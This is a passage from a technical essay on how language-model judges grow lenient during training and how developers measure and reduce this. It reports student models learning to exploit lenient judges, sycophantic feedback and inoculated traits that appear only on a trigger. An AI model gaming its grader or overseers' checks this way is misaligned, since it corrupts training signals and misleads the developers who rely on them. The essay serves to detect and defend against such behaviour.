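Zhou ran the test in the top row. The original judge accepted 65% of the 4B model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. For the 8B model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. Judges from other families also accepted more of the 4B model's new mistakes. Llama's rate rose from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. The answers had become more convincing, so restoring the original judge would not have solved the problem.

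How far a pass rate can exceed the truth depends on the student as well as the judge. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, then

*pass rate − a = (1 − a) · (1 − TNR) − a · (1 − TPR)*

The gap can never be more than *1 − a*. Zhou had kept accuracy low by stopping the models from reasoning before they answered, which left many wrong answers to exploit. When the 4B model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only 9 points. Low accuracy did not always lead to exploitation. The pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs with Gemma 3 12B and did not rise in the other two.

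A developer can exploit a lenient judge without any training by generating many answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Zhou found that when the judge chose from 16 programs for each problem, the rate at which it passed the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate by 59 percentage points, compared with 20 points when there was only one program per problem. The true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

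### When the student becomes the next judge

In a self-rewarding loop, the student from one round grades the next, so errors can accumulate. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on the accepted responses each time, and the new model produces good and bad responses in the same proportions as its training set. Real models don't follow their data this closely, but the assumption makes the effect easy to calculate. Each round multiplies the ratio of good responses to bad ones by

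*TPR / (1 − TNR)*

Starting from 40% good responses, with a TPR of 0.96 throughout, the share of good responses would be:

| Judge's TNR | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 in every round | 72% | 91% | 97% |
| 0.25 in every round | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| 0.25, then 0.15, then 0.05 | 46% | 49% | 49% |

Even a very lenient judge still improves the student, but slowly, if its leniency stays the same. If each new judge is more lenient than the last, progress soon stops, but the share of responses accepted rises from 83% to 90% and then 95%, so a developer watching only that figure would think the run was succeeding. If the student learned to write bad responses that the judge accepted more often than good ones, the multiplier would fall below 1 and each round would make the student worse.

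Training a model to write better responses does not necessarily make it a more lenient judge. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop, for example, ranked responses more accurately in later rounds. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) also reports improvement in an 11-billion-parameter judge of images and text, trained over four rounds on comparisons it had helped to generate. Its accuracy rose steadily on general questions and on spotting invented details, but fluctuated on a test of correctness. In these tests, the judge only had to pick the better of two responses, so the results, like rankings, would not show whether it had started to overrate everything.

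*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares a self-rewarding model's verdicts on arguments with human ratings before and after training, because training changes the judge along with the writer. The judge, a Gemma 4 model with 4 billion parameters, agreed with people on 78.5% of the pairs where it chose the same argument in both orders. It gave no consistent verdict on 33.5% of pairs, and training counted these as ties. This keeps the model from being trained on a preference for whichever argument comes first or last, but not on a preference for persuasive style that holds in both orders.

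In a further test, Zhou's loop ran for five rounds. The pass rate climbed to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy barely changed. Most of the damage therefore happened early, and later rounds neither repaired it nor made it much worse. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but they offer little reassurance about loops of this kind. The reward in that paper is the probability that the model assigns to its own response, so it involves no grading prompt that could be lenient.

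A lenient judge is more dangerous when the student can drift far from the original model. Without a penalty for drifting, two of Yue and Vance's Llama students with a lenient judge answered 39% of new questions correctly, down from 75% before training. A smaller student, also trained without the penalty, gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions, because its judge accepted it. Wang also used no penalty, which may partly explain why accuracy collapsed in some of Wang's runs. Students learned rewarded wrong answers mainly when they met the same question again, so a training loop that reuses a small set of prompts gives them more chances to learn such answers.

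The grading prompt can also make judges more lenient. *Context Over Content* (2026) told judges that their verdicts would have consequences and counted how often they flagged unsafe responses. In 58 of 72 comparisons, they flagged no more than before, and in most of the affected cases they flagged fewer. Where flagging dropped, it fell by an average of about 17% in relative terms. A developer who explains in the prompt that the scores will be used to retrain a model might therefore get more generous scores.

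Checks from outside the loop, such as Moonshot's tasks with checkable answers, can limit the drift. A frozen judge can't become more lenient, but Wang's results show that students can still learn to exploit it.

A reward model can also bring flattery back into feedback that had little of it. Papadatos and Freedman had an assistant write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the one that an ordinary reward model scored highest. As the number of comments per poem increased, the chosen comments depended more on whether the user claimed to like or dislike the poem. If a developer saved comments selected this way as feedback data, the next model would learn from examples more sycophantic than what the assistant usually wrote.

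## Reducing leniency in the data, the judge and the reward

A developer can try to reduce leniency in the training data, in the judge, or in the way training uses the judge's scores. Better data also improves the feedback users get, but it will make the judge stricter only if inflated praise in the data helped make it lenient. Changes to the judge and the reward can work whatever the cause of the leniency, and they are usually quicker to test.

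### Rewriting the feedback data

An auditor first has to find the comments that overpraise. SyPr can pick out candidates, and a model can do much of the labelling. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how well their automatic annotator agreed with human labels on whether a sentence praised the person, the process, the outcome or nothing. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.693, compared with 0.624 between the two human annotators. On the intensity of praise, it did worse than people (0.621 against 0.750). Judgements of the work's quality still have to come from experts or tests, and obtaining them is the main cost.

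The editor then changes the verdict and leaves the tone alone. Suppose a beginner submits this function:

```
def remove_negatives(numbers):
    for n in numbers:
        if n < 0:
            numbers.remove(n)
    return numbers
```

The original comment might be:

> Excellent work! This is clean, professional code, and you've clearly mastered loops. You could add a short comment at the top.

An accurate rewrite would be:

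> You chose a good name. I knew what the function was for before I read it. It doesn't work yet, but you're close. Given `[-1, -2, 3]`, it returns `[-2, 3]`, because removing an item while you loop over a list makes Python skip the next one. You can avoid that by building a new list with `return [n for n in numbers if n >= 0]`.

The rewrite is as friendly as the original, but it tells the beginner that the function fails and gives an input that proves it, so anyone can check the criticism by running the code. Such checks matter because a model that writes thousands of these comments may invent faults, and training on invented faults would teach a different bad habit. A comment on an essay should point to a particular paragraph or claim so that an expert can check it.

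Correcting inflated comments is not enough if most of the submitted work is good. If 95% of the submissions deserve praise, a model can match 95% of the verdicts by praising everything. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B on problems about greatest common divisors. In every example, the user proposed a correct answer, and the response praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the steps. Training on these correct confirmations made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers.

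The data therefore needs many examples of weak work paired with specific criticism. The audit described earlier, which compares praise with trusted quality scores, can check the balance.

Preference data should also pair equally friendly comments on the same work, one accurate and one inflated, so that they differ mainly in their verdict. If the preferred comment is accurate but cold and the rejected one is inflated but warm, the model may learn to be cold.

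No published study appears to have measured how this kind of rewriting affects blind grades. If a model's comments begin to match the quality of the work but its blind grades don't change, the leniency in the grades probably has another source. If the model starts to find fault with good work, the editors have made the feedback too critical.

### Training on flawed data without learning the flaw

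Rewriting a large data set may be too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train on flawed examples without teaching the flaw.

**Inoculation prompting** changes the request in the training data and leaves the flattering response as it is. During training, the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a default. The model is then used with ordinary prompts. For feedback data, a developer might add "Rate this work higher than it deserves" to every request that precedes an inflated comment.

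Wichers and colleagues tried this on the divisor problems. Most prompts telling the model that the user was correct made it less likely to confirm wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. Prompts asking for gushing praise reduced the praise in later responses, but most of them left wrong confirmations as common as before or made them more common. A developer who wants to keep a model's judgments accurate should therefore write a prompt about the judgment, since a prompt about tone may change only the tone.

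In a second experiment, which was closer to grading, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 for how positive they were. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that had learned to add points for ambience would do badly. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to this bias. This shows that the method can keep a bias in training data out of a model's later scores, but it was not a test of leniency, because the scores measured a reviewer's mood and not the quality of anyone's work.

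The prompt's wording matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidate prompts on the model before training and choosing the one that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour. How strongly a prompt did this predicted its success well for the restaurant reviews (a correlation of 0.90) and moderately for the divisor problems (0.57).

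Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to. A separate paper by Tan and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggests that a model may still learn the trait but show it only when something in the prompt triggers it. A judge trained this way could grade strictly under a plain prompt and generously under one that mentions encouragement, so a tester should try both. Both papers studied only supervised fine-tuning.

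**Penalising drift.** *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways of stopping narrow training from spoiling a model's wider behaviour. Adding some examples of good behaviour to the training mix was not enough. A simple KL divergence penalty, applied to those examples, did better than more sophisticated methods. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. All the methods involved some trade-off between new skills and good behaviour.

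This suggests that adding a few hundred critical comments to a large flattering data set may not fix it. A developer could also apply the penalty to blind grading prompts so that training on feedback leaves grades roughly unchanged, but that would preserve any leniency the model already had.

**Steering during training.** Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used their persona vectors to steer models towards an unwanted trait during training. The idea resembles inoculation. If the added vector already supplies the flattery, training should build less of it into the weights. It is unknown whether this protects blind grades.

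**Editing selected neurons.** O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, retrained only about 3% of the neurons in one type of layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used sparse autoencoders and a linear probe to choose the neurons that best predicted sycophantic responses, froze everything else, and trained on examples that resisted a user's false belief. In the first three rows of the table, the figures are the percentage of responses that sided with the user, and 50% is neutral. In the last two, a higher score means more sycophancy:

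| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on language research | 91.3 → 50.0 | 98.6 → 83.4 |
| Opinions on philosophy | 90.4 → 50.2 | 98.7 → 60.8 |
| Opinions on politics | 50.2 → 79.6 | 74.2 → 86.1 |
| Favouring the user's idea over someone else's | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.98 → 0.54 |
| Accepting delusional statements | 2.90 → 3.30 | 3.00 → 3.43 |

O'Brien and colleagues count politics among their improvements, but their figures show that both models became more sycophantic on it. On the fourth test, which is the most relevant to feedback on work, the smaller model got worse and the larger one improved. None of the tests measured blind grading. The method needs little data, but a developer who checked only the first two rows would have missed that the models got worse in the others.

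**Penalising flattery in the reward.** The corrected reward from Papadatos and Freedman subtracts a multiple of a linear probe's sycophancy score *S* from the original reward *R*:

*new reward = R − λS*

The researchers chose *λ* so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward across different comments on the same poem. Selecting comments with the new reward made them depend less on whether the user liked the poem, while the ordinary reward had the opposite effect.

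The experiment measured comments to users, not grades, and it selected among finished comments instead of using reinforcement learning. Like other tests that vary a cue, it misses praise that is too high for everyone. The method requires access to the reward model's activations, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. If the probe's scores keep falling during training but human readers notice as much flattery as before, the model has probably learned to flatter in ways that the probe misses.

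### Changing the judge and what it sees

The simplest way to keep feedback training from affecting a judge is to use a model that never had any. A developer can save a copy of the model before training on feedback data and fine-tune that copy only to grade, or start again from the pretrained model, as Bai and colleagues did for most of their comparisons. The developer must then maintain a second model, which may follow instructions less well. If the separate judge is just as lenient on the same labelled works, feedback training was not the main cause of the leniency.

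Hiding the author from the judge takes less effort. As in a blind test, the developer removes names and remarks about the work, and starts a new conversation for each evaluation. The new conversation matters most when a model reviews its own work. Clues can remain in the text, so it's worth asking another model to guess from the cleaned version who wrote it or how the author feels about it. If it often guesses correctly, the judge could too.

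A judge that must list faults before giving a score should be less likely to approve work without reading it closely. A useful prompt requires the judge to quote the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it and, for code, to supply an input that makes the program fail. The developer can then check a sample of the lists to see whether the judge still misses faults in bad work or invents them in good work.

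Judges can remain lenient even with this requirement. Jain and colleagues told their judges to identify the student's mistakes, compare the program with a corrected version, and analyse each piece of feedback before classifying it. The prompt also included test results for the student's program. Most judges still had a TNR below 25%. These steps may have helped, but the researchers did not run the judges without them.

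The test results in that prompt could show that the student's program failed, but not whether the advice would fix it. A better check would apply the suggested change and run the tests again. An author's nervousness or polished prose doesn't affect the results of executable tests. But the tests miss anything nobody thought to test, and an unreadable program can pass them all.

When no program can check a piece of work, a judge can compare it with a reference answer. This works best when there are few good answers. An essay can be excellent without resembling the reference, and a judge that relies too heavily on the reference will reject it. The test set should therefore include good but unusual work.

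### Why a panel of judges helps so little

Taking a majority vote among several lenient judges does not correct their leniency, partly because voting amplifies whichever verdict is already more common. If each judge rejects only 25% of bad work, a majority of five judges with independent errors would reject only about 10%.

The second is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues measured the correlation *ρ* between errors in repeated votes, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always occur together. On deliberately difficult comparisons, *ρ* was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges.

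To predict how often a majority will be right, they let the difficulty of each item vary. For an average accuracy of *p*, the chance *q* of a correct vote on a given item follows a beta distribution:

*q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1*

When *ρ* is high, *q* is close to 0 or 1 for most items, so votes on the same item usually agree. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 94% of the time. With *ρ* = 0.7, the majority is right only 81% of the time, so the developer pays five times as much to gain one percentage point of accuracy.

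The correction fitted the real panels with a median error of 0.8 percentage points on the difficult comparisons, against 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence. Panels that combined different model families also did worse than they would have if their judges had erred independently. Using judges from several companies may help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

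The results from Jain and colleagues are consistent with judges tending to miss the same faults. If 14 judges each missed 75% of the invalid feedback items independently, all 14 would miss the same item about 2% of the time, but more than a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge. No voting rule can catch those items, because no judge flagged them.

### The minority veto and the regression correction

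Jain and colleagues tried to get round the majority problem by giving a minority a veto. Under their best rule, feedback counted as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. They also tried a statistical correction, described below. The table shows the largest error in estimating what share of a model's feedback was valid:

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
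| Majority vote, original verdicts | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing unreadable verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human-labelled models | 15.8 |
| Regression with five human-labelled models | 1.2 |

Repairing unreadable verdicts accounted for most of the improvement in majority voting. The repairs made little difference to the veto, because a missing verdict doesn't count as a rejection.

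The veto raised the TNR to 30.9%, from 19.2% for the majority vote, with a TPR of 95.5%, but it still accepted more than two-thirds of the bad feedback. Its estimates were accurate mainly because two kinds of error nearly cancelled. With 92.5% of the feedback valid, it would wrongly reject about 4% of all items and wrongly accept about 5%, so the overall pass rate would be about right. If only 40% were valid, the same error rates would give a pass rate of 80%.

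This makes the veto a poor filter for training data. If 400 of 1,000 responses were good, it would accept 382 good ones and about 415 bad ones. Only 48% of the accepted responses would be good, compared with 46% for the single lenient judge in the earlier filtering example. The rule also needs human labels, since the researchers used them to set the threshold at four.

The regression estimates all the judges' error rates together. For each pair of a judge and a model that writes feedback, it predicts the pass rate from the judge's TPR and TNR and the share of the model's feedback that is valid, using the same arithmetic as the pass-rate correction described earlier. With 14 models in both roles, there are 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns. The regression is fitted to match the pass rates while staying close to human labels for some of the models. Without those labels, its estimates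 of valid feedback tend to be too high, like the judges' own. With labels for one model, it matched the best voting rule, and more labels reduced the error further.

The comparison between 1.2 and 2.8 points makes the regression look a little better than it should, because 1.2 is an average error and 2.8 is the worst of six. Human labels existed for only six models, so the researchers calibrated on five and tested on the remaining one, then repeated this for each combination and averaged the errors.

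Labelling the feedback from five of the models took about 200 hours of human work. Like the pass-rate correction, the method assumes stable error rates, which self-preference or a new kind of mistake could change. Most importantly for training, it corrects the total and not the individual verdicts. A developer can use it to estimate that about 40% of a batch is good, which helps in choosing between two models, but can't use it to identify the good responses or assign a reward to each one.

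### Using the scores more safely in training

A developer should prefer comparisons to a fixed pass mark when the judge's scores are all too high or all too low by about the same amount, for weak, average and strong work and for polished and plain work. An error of this kind cancels when two pieces of work are compared with each other, but not when one is scored against a pass mark. The judge should make each comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

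A comparison always has a winner, so the best of four bad essays still earns a reward. When responses must meet a minimum standard, such as code having to run, a separate check should enforce it. If the trained model keeps winning the judge's comparisons against its earlier version but human readers don't prefer it, the judge is probably overrating one kind of response.

Whatever form the reward takes, people should label a random sample of accepted responses in every round of training. With 200 labels per round, a fall in the share of good responses from 72% to 60% would be distinguishable from chance variation. The labellers should not know which round a response came from, because they may expect later responses to be better.

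They should label some rejected responses too, because a sample of accepted work can't reveal good work that the judge threw away. Let *p* be the judge's pass rate, *a* the share of accepted responses that people consider good, and *b* the same share among rejected responses. Then:

*TPR = a · p / [a · p + b · (1 − p)]*

*TNR = (1 − b)(1 − p) / [(1 − b)(1 − p) + (1 − a) · p]*

If the judge accepts 83.4% of responses, and people find that 46% of the accepted responses and 10% of the rejected ones are good, the TPR is 0.96 and the TNR is 0.25. Repeating the calculation each round shows whether the judge is getting worse at catching the model's current mistakes.

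### When the judge becomes too harsh

Any judge can reach a TNR of 1 by rejecting everything, and even a modest rise in TNR can be worthless. Suppose a developer takes the judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 and turns a random fifth of its acceptances into rejections. The TNR rises to 0.40, but the TPR falls to 0.77. Their sum drops from 1.21 to 1.17, so the verdicts contain less information about quality than before.

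A developer should never report a judge's true negative rate without its true positive rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more good feedback than any other judge Jain and colleagues tested, but its two rates add up to 1.37, so it was still better than a typical lenient judge at telling good feedback from bad.

Prompts that discourage sycophancy can also make a model less competent. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the prompt that halved the positivity of Llama 3.1 8B's comments also reduced its accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9% on MMLU and from 62.4% to 37.2% on TriviaQA. The prompt that worked best on Qwen2.5 7B's comments reduced its accuracy from 67.9% to 52.4% on MMLU and from 39.6% to 20.4% on TriviaQA. A judge made harsher by such a prompt may also assess work less accurately.

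A model that resists users may also resist good evidence. In the same study, when a user endorsed a position, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source such as a textbook endorsed the position, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Opus also resisted correction when the source was right and its own answer was wrong. Prompts and steering that reduced deference to users also reduced deference to reliable sources.

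This could make a reference answer less effective, because it is also information in the prompt that the judge has to accept over its own opinion. After any change meant to reduce sycophancy, a tester should give the judge questions it gets wrong without a reference answer, add the correct reference, and check that it now accepts right answers.

### Deciding whether an assistant may serve as a judge

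1. **Write down what the verdicts will do.** Ranking responses, filtering them and setting a grade require different things of a judge. Estimate what share of the real work is good.
2. **Test it blind.** Use at least 100 good works and 300 bad ones with trusted labels, including bad works with subtle faults. If TPR and TNR add up to little more than 1, don't use the assistant as a judge.
3. **Calculate what it would let through.** With a share *g* of good work, the share of good work among acceptances is *g · TPR / [g · TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR)]*. When 40% of the work is good and both rates are 0.9, this is 86%. If the result is too low for the purpose, don't use the judge as a filter.
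4. **For ranking, check the errors by type of work.** A judge that is a point too generous to everything can rank. One that is generous only to polished work should not supply a reward.
5. **Put the author back.** Repeat part of the test with a proud remark from the author, and with the assistant's own work in the conversation where it wrote it. If the verdicts change, use the assistant only where the developer can remove those cues.
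6. **If it fails, try the cheap repairs first.** Hide the author, add tests or references, and try another model before retraining anything. Measure both rates again on works that played no part in choosing the repair.
7. **If it passes and will supply reward, keep checking.** Label accepted and rejected samples every round, and stop training when the judge's pass rate rises but the share of good work does not.
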